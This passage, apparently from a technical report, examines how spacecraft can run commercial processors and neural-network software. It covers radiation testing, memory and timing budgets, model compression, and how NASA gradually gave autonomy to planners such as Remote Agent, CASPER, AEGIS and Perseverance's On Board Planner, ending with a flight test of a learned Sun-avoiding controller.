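Radiation can also cause failures in parts of the computer other than the processor. In August 2022, The Aerospace Corporation exposed seven solid-state drives from three manufacturers to 202 MeV protons while computers wrote, read and checked data on them. According to Lupu and colleagues, the Western Digital drives had a tenth as many functional interrupts as the others, and one drive from another maker failed permanently. For the chosen Western Digital model, the testers predicted about 0.5 interrupts and 0.05 destructive failures a year in an orbit near 500 kilometres. That destructive failure rate means roughly a 10 percent chance of losing the drive within two years.

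The test did not fully assess accumulated dose, and the testers could not rule out latch-up because they could not measure the drives' current. They also saw hints of corrupted data when they used smaller test blocks.

Lupu and colleagues then flew the drive with a Jetson TX2 NX. They checked every file after six months and again after a year and found no corruption. They also noticed no radiation faults in the Jetson. The flight is good evidence about stored files but very weak evidence about interrupts, because the drive was on for only about 45 hours that year. A drive with 0.5 interrupts per year of operation would average about 0.003 in that time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5 per year would take about six years of continuous operation without an interrupt.

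Starcloud, an American company that wants to build data centres in orbit, has flown a far more powerful chip. Its 60-kilogram satellite launched in November 2025 with an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU that draws 350 to 700 watts depending on the version. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main aim is to find out whether such a chip can work reliably despite radiation, vacuum and repeated heating and cooling.

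The H100 has since trained a small language model on Shakespeare's works and run a version of Google's Gemini. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* reports that another Starcloud GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, failed during launch. Launch vibration can ruin a commercial part before it is exposed to radiation in orbit. The H100's results show that it can do useful work in orbit, but not that every calculation was correct. Accounts of the flight give no error rates, and The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* notes that no outsider has verified the company's claimed firsts.

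Heavy ions are the strongest reason for caution beyond low orbit. Proton tests like those on Google's chip and the drives cannot rule out latch-up that needs a more heavily ionizing particle, and a destructive latch-up on the way to Jupiter could end a mission that took ten years to build. Planetary missions usually can't replace a failed spacecraft the way a constellation operator can replace a satellite, so hardened chips remain the sensible choice for their essential systems.

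Many projects can use both. Military Embedded Systems' *Hybrid space architectures* describes designs that separate functions needing high assurance from those needing high performance, so that a fault in one part doesn't spread. Lupu and colleagues' satellite works partly this way. A radiation-tolerant microcontroller connects the Jetson to the rest of the spacecraft and can restore the Jetson's files to their state at launch.

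A hardened computer with its own power supply would run the docking spacecraft's rangefinder and braking program, and a commercial computer would run the vision network. If the commercial computer restarted, the spacecraft would lose its best distance estimates for a minute but could still back away.

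## Fitting a model into flight memory, power and time

Two short calculations show whether a network has any chance of running on a given flight computer. For memory:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters are the weights and biases, and training software usually stores each one in 32 bits, or 4 bytes. For the shortest possible running time:

time = number of operations ÷ operations per second

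The most important operation in a network is the multiply-add, which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total.

### Three models on one processor

A processor like Perseverance's, with a 200 MHz clock and 256 MB of memory, would perform 200 million multiply-adds per second if it completed one per clock cycle.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bytes each | Multiply-adds | Shortest time |
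|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with six layers of 512 nodes | 1.3 million | 5 MB | 1.3 million | 7 ms |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 26 million | 102 MB | 4.1 billion per image | 20 s |
| Language model | 7 billion | 28 GB | 7 billion per word fragment | Does not fit |

The controller is at the upper end of the sizes that Hobbs and colleagues consider usual, and it fits easily. It uses each weight once per run, whereas ResNet-50 applies the same small groups of weights at many positions in the image and so does about 160 multiply-adds per weight. An image network can therefore fit in memory and still be far too slow. A rover could take 20 seconds to sort each of yesterday's photographs, but a lander descending at 50 metres per second would fall a kilometre in that time.

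The language model needs more than 100 times the available memory. Storing each weight in half a byte would still leave it 14 times too large.

Weights also share memory with the rest of the flight software and with the network's intermediate results, which can be large for images. The radio link is sometimes a tighter limit than memory. At 9,600 bits per second, a 5 MB network takes about 69 minutes to send, or seven ten-minute passes over a ground station.

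### Why real times are longer

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe a learned attitude controller that they first tested in orbit in October 2025, on the small German satellite InnoCube. The network has 39 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 nodes and three outputs, or about 10,900 weights in total. At one multiply-add per cycle, the satellite's 40 MHz microcontroller would run it in 0.27 ms. It actually took about 38 ms, or 140 times as long. Djebko and colleagues had made no special effort to optimize the code, and didn't need to, because the satellite updates its commands only once a second.

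The processor spends much of its time on work that the calculation leaves out, such as reading instructions, counting loops and computing activation functions. Some small processors also lack circuits for floating-point numbers, so they need many instructions to multiply two such numbers.

A processor can spend longer waiting for data than doing arithmetic. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, but the six-layer controller's 5.2 MB of weights would not fit in many caches. If the processor has to fetch the weights from main memory 32 bytes at a time and waits 50 cycles for each fetch, the roughly 164,000 fetches add 41 ms to the 7 ms of arithmetic.

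The estimate can also be too pessimistic for a chip with vector units, which completes several multiply-adds per cycle. For such chips, engineers should divide by the peak throughput instead.

### The worst case

Flight control software must meet deadlines. If a controller has to produce a command every 100 ms, an average computing time of 20 ms does not guarantee that every command will arrive on time. At ten commands a second, or 864,000 a day, a controller that is late once in 100,000 times is late about nine times a day. Until a late command arrives, the vehicle continues with the old one. A satellite turning at 1 degree per second moves only a tenth of a degree in 100 ms, but in a one-minute delay it would turn 60 degrees, perhaps past the Sun.

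Engineers want to know the worst-case execution time, the longest that the program could take on the flight computer. This is easier to determine for an ordinary network, which does the same sequence of operations for every input, than for a planner, which may search for a long time before it finds an answer.

The time still varies, because it depends on what else the computer is doing. Another program that runs between inferences may push the weights out of the cache, so the processor has to fetch them again. The cores of a multicore chip usually share main memory, so a camera program that copies images on one core can slow down a controller on another. A more urgent task can also interrupt the controller. Timing the controller on an otherwise idle computer misses these delays.

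Pérez-Muñoz, López-García and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Deep Reinforcement Learning for the real-time attitude control*, estimated the worst-case running time of a neural network that controls a satellite with electromagnets and has a deadline of 100 ms. They ran it thousands of times on a 168 MHz processor, and the longest run took 9.72 ms. They also used a tool that calculates the time for the slowest path through the code without running it, which gave an upper limit of 12.4 million cycles, or 73.9 ms.

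The calculated limit is more than seven times the measured maximum because the tool counts combinations of paths that may never occur. The true worst case is probably between the two. Both figures meet the deadline, but Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues assumed that the computer's two other tasks, housekeeping and communication, never delay the controller. If those tasks could delay it by more than 26 ms, the calculated limit would no longer guarantee a command on time. Such limits are much harder to calculate for a multicore commercial chip, where the delay from shared memory depends on every program that is running.

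### Measured times on space computers

In the 2024 study mentioned earlier, Dunlap and colleagues timed learned controllers and safety filters on three commercial Jetson boards and the radiation-tolerant Unibap iX10. The study's 2025 conference version lists Hamilton as first author. Each controller has two hidden layers of 256 nodes. All the programs ran on the computers' CPUs, without using the graphics processors.

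The table gives times in milliseconds for one of the Jetsons and for the iX10. The typical time is the average of the middle half of the results. In these tests, the filters received random commands instead of commands from a network.

| Program | Orin Nano, typical | Orin Nano, longest | iX10, typical | iX10, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.8 | 5.3 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Filter with a formula | 4.4 | 148 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
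| Filter that predicts the backup manoeuvre | 17 | 64 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Filter that checks the next time step | 25 | 367 | 8.8 | 60,000 |

The iX10 ran the network about 33 times as fast as the Orin Nano, although its clock is only 2.4 times as fast. Much of the difference probably comes from the software, because the team used Python on the Jetsons and C++ on the iX10. The network needs about 70,000 multiply-adds, which would take 0.019 ms on the iX10 at one per cycle. The measured 0.025 ms is close to that, so the simple estimate can be quite accurate when the code is efficient.

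The filter in the last row solves a harder optimization problem, and the number of steps it needs varies. On the iX10 it typically finished in 8.8 ms, but the average was 317 ms, and the testers set the solver to stop after 60 seconds. They concluded that every other combination could run ten times a second. The results mostly support this, but the filter with a formula once took 148 ms on the Orin Nano, longer than the 100 ms that rate allows. This happened in tests that included unsafe starting states, where a spacecraft most needs its filter.

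*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes the longest times as "well below 2 milliseconds" for the networks and most of the filters on both kinds of processor. The 2024 measurements of the network alone support this for the iX10 but not for the Jetsons.

A filter's running time can also depend on the network. The solver for the next-step filter finishes sooner when the network's command is already safe. On the iX10, its longest run took 62 ms with a network that received 11 inputs and 60 seconds with one that received six. Retraining the network therefore invalidates the timing tests for this type of filter, though the safety proof may still hold.

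None of the computers was radiation-hardened. At 200 MHz, the same network would need at least 0.35 ms. If the code were as inefficient as InnoCube's, it would take about 49 ms, which meets a 100 ms deadline but leaves only about 51 ms for a filter and everything else.

### Power

A fast computer may draw more current than the spacecraft can supply. Lupu and colleagues found this on the ground, when the Jetson in a copy of their satellite's electronics lost power after about 30 seconds of training. They had already tested the power supply by making the graphics processor multiply matrices continuously. That test used more power on average, but training produced brief current spikes that pulled the voltage below the 12 volts the computer needed.

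They fixed the problem by switching the Jetson from its 20-watt mode to its 15-watt mode. Switching power modes changes the clock speeds, so a project that does this has to repeat its timing tests. It also needs to run the real network in its power tests, because a substitute with the same average load may not produce the same spikes.

### Quantization

If a network is too large or slow, engineers can compress it. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127. A weight *w* becomes the integer *q*:

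q = round(w / s) + z

Here *s* is the step between neighbouring values and *z* is the integer that stands for zero. The computer recovers an approximate weight with:

w ≈ s × (q − z)

Suppose the weights in a layer run from −0.4 to 0.875. Dividing this range of 1.275 into 255 steps gives *s* = 0.005, and setting *z* to −48 makes −0.4 correspond to −128. For a weight of 0.2134, *w*/*s* is 42.68, which rounds to 43, so *q* is −5. The recovered weight is 0.005 × 43 = 0.215, an error of 0.0016.

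Rounding changes each weight in this layer by at most 0.0025, but a node's total combines many of these errors. With 512 inputs of size 1, random rounding errors would typically shift the total by about 0.03. If one unusually large weight stretched the range to 10, the step would grow to about 0.04 and every small weight would become less accurate.

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts their memory to a quarter, so ResNet-50 would shrink from 102 MB to 26 MB. The smaller format saves time only if the processor handles small integers faster or would otherwise be waiting for data from memory.

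#### The cloud detector on Phi-Sat-1

Phi-Sat-1, an ESA mission launched in September 2020, carried a network that identified cloudy images so that the satellite didn't waste bandwidth transmitting them. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) calls the mission the first official attempt to run a deep image network on a dedicated accelerator aboard a satellite.

*CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) explains how the accelerator, an Intel Myriad 2, shaped the design of the network. The chip's memory for intermediate results limited the images to 512 by 512 pixels, and the software tools accepted only three colour bands, although the training images had 13. The network also had to fit in 5 MB so that operators could send a replacement over the slow uplink.

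The chip also calculated in 16-bit floating point, while the training computer used 32 bits. A 5 MB limit allows 2.5 million weights at 16 bits each but only 1.25 million at 32. The designers warned that converting the weights to 16 bits could change the network's behaviour unpredictably, so they used quantization-aware training, which accounts for the rounding during training. They continued training until the original and converted weights differed by less than 0.01.

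The mission required at least 85 percent accuracy and at most 1.2 percent false positives, meaning usable images wrongly marked as cloudy. The network met both requirements, with 92 percent accuracy and 1 percent false positives on test images adapted from another satellite. These figures do not show how much accuracy the network lost to 16-bit arithmetic. ESA used the same type of chip again in Phi-Sat-2, which launched in August 2024 and also processes images in orbit.

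### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole nodes that seem to contribute little. Removing scattered weights may save less memory than expected, because the computer has to store the positions of those that remain. If engineers remove half the weights from an 8-bit network and use one byte to record the position of each remaining weight, the file stays the same size. Removing whole nodes is simpler. Cutting each layer of the six-layer controller from 512 nodes to 384 reduces the weights between layers by 44 percent and the running time by about as much.

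Engineers often combine pruning with quantization, so published results rarely show how much accuracy is lost to each. In one set of cloud-detection networks intended for small satellites, the two together lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percent. The fastest network processed 57 images a second at about 2.5 watts, or 0.04 joules per image. Another project used the same combination to fit four well-known image networks onto a microcontroller, shrinking them from tens of megabytes to less than one. Their loss of accuracy ranged from 0.4 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the network.

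Pruning can also remove parts of a network that are needed for safety. Suppose a node in the Sun-avoiding controller becomes active only when the sensor is about to turn too close to the Sun. The node does nothing in most tests, so a method that ranks nodes by their average contribution would remove it early. The controller's average score would hardly change, but it would lose its protection against pointing the sensor too close to the Sun.

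### Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". The satellite that Lupu and colleagues flew in 2025 and 2026 used a student network to pick out the Moon in thermal images. The team first trained the student on the ground, using about 14 million pictures, to reproduce the internal outputs of DINO, a much larger general-purpose image network. They then trained it further on images from orbit. The student's weights took up 6.5 MB, slightly more than Phi-Sat-1's limit.

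To measure the benefit of distillation, the team trained the same small network with and without a teacher to label the parts of spacecraft in pictures. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. Distillation raised the score from 0.683 to 0.756 on a public collection of 3,117 images, but only from 0.971 to 0.972 on the team's own laboratory images, which were much more alike. It helped more when the team used only an eighth of the laboratory training images, raising the score from 0.933 to 0.947.

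The distilled network was more accurate than the ordinary one but slower. On the same type of computer as the satellite's, it took 92.6 ms per image, compared with 49.4 ms for the ordinary network, probably because the team had to widen part of the student so that its internal outputs matched the teacher's. The extra time was harmless because the satellite processed only one or two images a second. Distillation let a network small enough to fly learn from one that was too large, but this case shows that it doesn't necessarily produce the fastest network.

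### Testing the compressed model again

Compression changes the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, so the compressed version is a different item from the one that passed the earlier tests. Even a tiny change can break a proven property. The repaired Sun-avoiding network accepted a command if this score was above zero:

score = max(0, angle − 40) − 5

If rounding turns the 5 into 4.9, the network accepts any angle above 44.9 degrees instead of 45. The proof for the original network does not apply to the rounded network, which breaks the rule.

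The ECSS handbook says that a compressed model can go through all the evaluation and test steps again, first on the development computer and then on the flight hardware. Running time and power depend on the hardware, so they cannot be measured on the development computer. If the compressed model performs badly, the handbook suggests another compression method, quantization-aware training, a smaller design or new training data. A project could repeat only some of the tests, but skipping the behaviour tests would be unwise, because a compressed network may fail where the original did not.

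Engineers should compare a network's results before and after compression image by image and look at each new mistake, because average accuracy doesn't show how many there are. Suppose a network classifies 9,200 of 10,000 images correctly before compression and 9,180 afterwards. The compressed version might have made 20 new mistakes, or it might have made 320 and corrected 300 old ones.

#### Different arithmetic on the ground and in flight

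Outputs can change even if the flight computer stores exactly the same weights. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, which gives:

(2048 + 1) − 2048 = 0

(2048 − 2048) + 1 = 1

A graphics processor on the ground adds many numbers in parallel, while a simple flight processor may add them one at a time. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice in a multiply-add, and software libraries use different approximations for activation functions.

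The differences are usually tiny and matter most when a score is close to a threshold, like the rounding errors in the aircraft-spotting network. In a controller they also carry over into later commands, although a stable control loop should correct most of them.

Requiring identical outputs from both computers is therefore unrealistic. Engineers can instead set a tolerance, run the same inputs through both versions and investigate every case where the decision changes. For a controller, they also need closed-loop tests on the flight processor to see whether the small differences die out or grow.

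The software that converts the network needs checking too. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues used a MATLAB tool to turn their controller into C code. One of the files has 43,303 lines but only 42 statements, presumably because nearly all of it is a list of numbers. ECSS's guidance on software metrics suggests 50 to 75 lines. Reviewers can read the 42 statements, but they have to rely on tests to check that the tool copied the numbers correctly. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues note that such a tool would need to be qualified before use in a safety system.

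## How agencies approved onboard planners and target selection

NASA has let spacecraft make some of their own decisions since 1999. In the best-known cases, people wrote the decision software and could read every line, but they could not list every schedule or target it might choose. Project officials had to approve the software without seeing most of its decisions first.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

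Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999. Controllers sent it goals, such as running the ion engine or photographing asteroids for navigation. A planner turned the goals into a sequence of activities with flexible start times, and an executive program turned each activity into commands. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of each device to identify failed devices and suggest repairs. If no repair worked, the executive requested a new plan.

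NASA originally wanted Remote Agent to run the whole mission, but during development reduced its role to an experiment lasting a few days. Conventional flight software ran the probe the rest of the time, and controllers could end the experiment from the ground.

The executive ran many tasks at once, which made it hard to test. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. In 1997, Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix at NASA translated part of the executive into a simplified model and used the model checker SPIN to explore the possible orders. They found five timing errors that nobody had noticed.

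On 18 May 1999, Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule, and controllers stopped the experiment. The cause was another timing error, which works like this:

1. A task checks whether an event has happened and finds that it hasn't.
2. Before the task goes to sleep, a second task signals the event.
3. The first task goes to sleep and waits for a signal that it has already missed.

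The programmers should have made the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt. One of the five errors from 1997 was the same kind of mistake in a different part of the executive. Model checking had therefore identified this kind of error but had not covered all the code.

The engineers judged that the fault was unlikely to recur and ran a second test with the same software for six hours on 21 May. They simulated several failures, including a thruster stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a control mode that didn't need that thruster. The test met the remaining objectives.

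### The Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing-1

NASA's next major planner, CASPER, flew on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that had already finished its one-year primary mission. The Autonomous Sciencecraft software searched images on board for events such as eruptions and floods. CASPER could then schedule another look at the same place, turn the satellite towards it and arrange to send the data down.

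JPL built the software, and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center operated the satellite. The two centers gave the software more authority in stages. In 2003 the satellite first ran only cloud detection, then carried out commands that CASPER had generated on the ground. That October, the onboard software took a calibration image and sent it to the ground by itself. It began taking science images in early 2004, and later that year it began ordering new observations based on what it had found.

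Several layers of software could stop a bad command. CASPER's model contained the operating limits, the executive checked commands again before sending them, and the satellite kept its original fault protection. According to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), the developers tested CASPER with typical, extreme and random parameter values, and varied conditions during execution. The software ran the satellite's science operations from late 2004 until NASA retired the satellite in 2017. CASPER also flew on IPEX, a small satellite that operated its payload autonomously for a year, according to *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020).

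### AEGIS and the choice of rocks

In 2007 engineers proposed CASPER for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, along with AEGIS, a program that picks rocks to study. NASA's Mars rover project approved AEGIS but turned down CASPER despite its record, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The Curiosity project later considered an onboard scheduler and also left it out. Hazelrig and colleagues give no reasons, but the difference in risk is a likely one. A scheduler controls power and heating, while a poor choice by AEGIS usually wastes only a measurement.

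AEGIS finds the outlines of rocks in an image and ranks them by properties that scientists choose in advance, such as size, shape and brightness. *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) describes how the version on Perseverance then points other instruments at the best target for detailed measurements, though AEGIS doesn't choose where the rover drives.

Its authority also grew between missions. From 2010, it chose rocks for Opportunity to photograph in follow-up images during long drives. From 2016, it aimed Curiosity's ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock to find out what the rock is made of. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes this development.

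Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that AEGIS had a 93 percent success rate on Curiosity at hitting the kind of material scientists wanted, compared with an estimated 24 percent without it. The comparison is fair because after a drive the alternative was to aim blindly or wait for instructions from Earth. However, the 93 percent measures agreement with the scientists' instructions, so it doesn't show how often AEGIS missed something interesting they hadn't asked for.

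### The planner on Perseverance

JPL began developing a new scheduler, the On Board Planner, in 2016. It took control of Perseverance's daily activities on 5 October 2023, more than two years after the landing.

Until then, operators fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. They had to schedule extra time in case activities ran long, so the rover often finished early and sat idle. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of Curiosity in which activities took on average 28 percent less time than planned.

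#### What the planner may decide

Operators still choose the activities and their priorities. They also specify when each activity may run, which activities depend on others, and how far the battery may drain. Within those limits, the planner decides when to start each activity, when to put the rover to sleep, and when to warm up its motors and instruments.

The planner takes the activities in order of priority, puts each one in a place in the schedule that satisfies every constraint, and never moves it afterwards. Suppose two hours are free and three activities take 70, 60 and 60 minutes, in order of priority. The planner schedules the first and has no room for the other two, although they would have filled the time exactly.

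JPL accepted such imperfect schedules because a more thorough search would take too long. Perseverance's processor can run at 200 MHz, but Parjan and Gaines say it runs at 133 MHz, and the planner shares the processor with the rest of the flight software.

A second program adjusts the schedule during the day. It can start an activity early if the previous one has finished, or delay it if a motor is still too cold. A larger deviation triggers a new schedule. Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average.

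The simple method also makes the planner easier to analyse. In an earlier talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) describes how JPL derived a formula for the planner's running time. The fastest-growing term increases with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number can multiply that part of the work by eight. Engineers also replaced one open-ended calculation with a table. They proved that the planner always finishes by showing that each part does a limited amount of work. They rejected a feature that would have used time more efficiently because the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

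#### Testing before the first use on Mars

The late start helped the testers because they could use hundreds of real plans from Perseverance's first two years. They converted some of these for the planner and ran them in a simulator that works six times faster than real time.

Most tests checked one function at a time. In one test, activity C could run only if activity A succeeded and activity B finished. The tester made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. It still ran D and E, because each required only that the activity before it had finished or had not been scheduled. A rover needs this behavior so that one failed activity does not cancel the rest of the day.

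Testers used 32 groups of tests to verify that the first release met 154 requirements, and reviewers had to approve the test plans and the results. The testers found 57 anomalies. Several critical ones involved heating, which depends on the time of day, the temperature and whether neighbouring activities can share a warm-up. Engineers either corrected the software or gave operators a rule for avoiding the problem.

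Operators also simulate each plan before they send it, because these tests did not guarantee that every future schedule would be sensible. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) explains that the ground planning tools use the same core algorithm as the rover. Operators can therefore predict how the rover may respond to a plan and reconstruct its decisions afterwards.

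#### Handing over control

JPL called its approach "crawl, walk, run". Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, gives the steps.

| Date | Where | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Twin rover on Earth | Selected activities, then a drive |
| May to July 2023 | Mars, first test | About 30 minutes of dummy activities |
| May to July 2023 | Mars, second test | Sleep, waking, radio contacts and some heating, with dummy activities |
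| May to July 2023 | Mars, third test | A whole Martian day of real work |
| August 2023 | Twin rover on Earth | Two days of plans in a rehearsal with the normal staff and deadlines |
| From October 2023 | Mars, first release | The timing of activities, but not their order |
| By May 2024 | Mars, second release | Order as well as timing, longer drives and optional activities |

The August rehearsal led to a project-level review of whether the team was ready. The planner fully met every rehearsal objective except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which it met partly. By then, more than 150 staff had taken a training course of over ten hours.

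The project never switched on some functions that engineers had already built, such as optimizing data volume. Waldram explains that they were not useful enough to justify the effort of verifying them and preparing operators to use them.

Operators also had to learn how the planner schedules activities. Hazelrig and colleagues found that people expected it to choose the most energy-efficient time for an activity, but it usually starts an activity as early as allowed. They trained operators to expect this and built tools to help them set better limits.

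#### What happened in service

By 25 September 2025, the planner had operated on 656 Martian days and run nearly 12,000 activities. In July 2024, it was in control when the rover collected a rock sample that may contain signs of ancient life.

The mission filed 159 anomaly reports between October 2023 and March 2025, 25 of them connected with the new system. Staff caught most of these problems on the ground. One flaw made the rover reject a plan, and in a few cases an activity did not run when expected. The mission returned to the old method while the Sun blocked communication in November 2023, and again for a software update, but never because of a fault in the planner.

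If each of the 656 days counts as an independent test, the failure-free formula gives 95 percent confidence that a fault serious enough to force a return to the old method would occur on fewer than one day in about 220. That is good evidence for a rover that can usually stop and wait for help, but it would be far too weak if a single software mistake could destroy the rover.

#### Measuring the gain in science

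The planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent, according to a paper described in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also reports a significant drop in idle time.

Some of the gain comes from activities that scientists mark as optional, according to Chien's 2025 talk. The rover does these only if it has time and energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the number of regular activities.

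This count could overstate or understate the benefit. It gives a short weather observation the same weight as a much longer measurement, and it depends on which activities operators label optional. Hazelrig and colleagues say operators use the label to get around cautious power predictions, so the old method might have included some of the same activities. But the count leaves out what Chien considers the more valuable benefit. When the rover ends a day with more charge, the team can skip a day of recharging and reach the next science target sooner. On one early drive, the rover went 70 metres farther than predicted, which freed a whole day.

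A total above 10 percent is therefore plausible. Any such figure depends on estimating what Perseverance would have done under the old method, because the rover can't repeat the same day with the planner switched off.

### EraDrive's software on Starling

In October 2026, EraDrive, a company that grew out of Stanford University, received clearance to test autonomous manoeuvring software on NASA's Starling satellites. Starling is a group of small satellites that NASA launched into low Earth orbit in 2023 to test cooperation between spacecraft. In *EraDrive Cleared to Test Autonomous Spacecraft Manoeuvring Software on NASA's Starling Mission*, Faleti (2026) presents the test as a step towards better onboard navigation and control.

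The clearance is for a test, so it doesn't show that NASA would accept the software for routine use. The conditions on the clearance matter more than they did for AEGIS, because a mistaken manoeuvre can put a satellite on a collision course. The important conditions are the largest change of speed the software may command, the distance it must keep from other satellites, and whether controllers can review a manoeuvre before it starts.

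### Extending authority in steps

NASA's projects mostly began with a short trial or a task in which mistakes would do little harm. Controllers could still take over, and NASA gave the software more authority after it had worked in flight.

A project can also limit a learned component with a short trial and a ground override, since neither depends on how the software reaches its decisions. Hobbs and colleagues' choice of attitude control for an early experiment follows the same reasoning. A ground override offers little protection during a landing, whether the software is hand-written or learned.

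The later steps are harder to copy with a neural network. When JPL allowed Perseverance's planner to reorder activities, engineers could see which code was involved and test its effect on the earlier functions. They could also leave unwanted functions switched off. A neural network has no separate code for each ability, so adding an ability usually means retraining the network.

A project could instead keep the network frozen and gradually relax the limits around it. The Sun-avoiding satellite might at first accept only commands that point it at least 90 degrees from the Sun, then 60 and finally 45. This avoids retraining, but a network's success at 90 degrees is weak evidence that it will succeed at 60.

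Repairs to a neural network are also less certain, because retraining may remove one bad answer without showing which other answers had the same cause. By contrast, engineers could trace a fault in Perseverance's planner to its cause, correct it and rerun the test that had revealed it. After the fault on Deep Space 1, they could search the rest of the code for the same mistake.

Running a copy on the ground works for a frozen network too, but only if engineers have the inputs in advance. They can vary the temperatures, battery levels and durations that affect Perseverance's schedule, but can't do the same for a camera image of a place the rover has not yet reached.

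In December 2025, JPL avoided this problem by running a learned model on Earth. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model chose a route for Perseverance without human route planners. R&D World reports that engineers then ran the drive commands through a simulation and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. They could approve each route without knowing how the model would behave on other terrain. Engineers would have no time for such a review if a learned controller were issuing commands every second in orbit.

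## Taking a learned controller from simulation to orbit

The Sun-avoiding network issued commands in orbit without anyone reviewing them first, so Hobbs and colleagues had to collect most of their evidence before the flight. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor-in-the-loop tests and eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, then flew the network on a CubeSat of about 10 by 20 by 30 centimetres. The weights stayed fixed in flight, but developers had used results during the ground campaign to produce new versions, so only some of those tests apply to the version that flew.

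### What the network commanded and how it learned

The network chose attitude waypoints, the directions in which the satellite should point next, and a conventional control board controlled the reaction wheels. A bad waypoint could still turn the sensor the wrong way.

The network trained in a simulator that used textbook equations of motion. At each step, it received the satellite's state and chose a waypoint, and the simulator calculated the next state. The network had to keep the sensor pointed at the target and away from the Sun with as little control effort as possible.

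Hobbs and colleagues name proximal policy optimization (PPO) as a typical algorithm for this kind of training. It uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from each state. If an action earns more than expected, it has a positive advantage, *A*, and the algorithm makes that action more likely. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, used PPO to train a robot for the International Space Station. They give the quantity that the algorithm tries to maximize, averaged over many actions:

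min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a successful action had a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further in the same update does not. This limits how much a few lucky runs can change what the network has already learned. The critic is not needed after training, so only the network that chooses actions has to fly.

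### What each test stage added

The simple simulator needed so little computation that the team could use it to search for failures, both by testing many combinations of conditions and by adaptive stress testing. They then moved to Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator, with a more detailed model of the actual satellite.

The processor-in-the-loop tests, which used Basilisk to simulate the satellite's motion, exposed two faults. The network sent commands too often, so the satellite had no time to settle between turns. The calculation of the waypoint commands also contained an error.

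Both faults involved the connection between the network and the satellite, and thousands of runs in a simpler model could easily miss them. Fixing the first also required a compromise, because the Sun moves further between commands when they are sent less often.

The hardware-in-the-loop tests added the twin control board and its reaction wheels. The team did not measure the force the wheels produced or simulate sensor and wheel faults, so these tests provide little evidence of how the network performs with broken hardware. The team also skipped tests on air bearings and robotic arms, mainly because the network did not use a camera.

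For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend fast, repeated work in the simple simulator, followed by focused processor tests. They recommend saving hardware tests for high-risk situations and final designs. Both of the specific faults they describe appeared during processor tests, which supports their emphasis on those tests.

### The flight and the lost target

In orbit, the network kept the sensor near the target while the Sun was far away and turned it aside as the Sun approached. At about 1,250 seconds, the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from the target and no longer met the pointing requirement. It stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun throughout.

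Whether the network was wrong to lose the target depends on how close the Sun was to it. If the Sun is 20 degrees from the target, the satellite can point 25 degrees to the other side of the target and meet both requirements. If the Sun is only 10 degrees away, the satellite would have to point 35 degrees from the target, which breaks the pointing requirement. No controller can meet both requirements when the separation is below 15 degrees, so giving up the target was the right choice if the Sun was that close and unnecessary otherwise.

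The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced what appears to be the same flight in July 2026. AFRL (2026) says that the network controlled the satellite within a single orbit and without human intervention, but doesn't mention the lost target. It also says that the watchdog and guardrails ran in "shadow mode", without acting on the satellite. If this was the same flight, the network avoided the Sun without help from the guardrails.

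When Hobbs and colleagues publish their guardrail analysis, shadow-mode data could show when a guardrail would have intervened, but not whether the satellite would have stayed safe afterwards, because it never carried out the guardrail's command.

#### How well the ground tests matched

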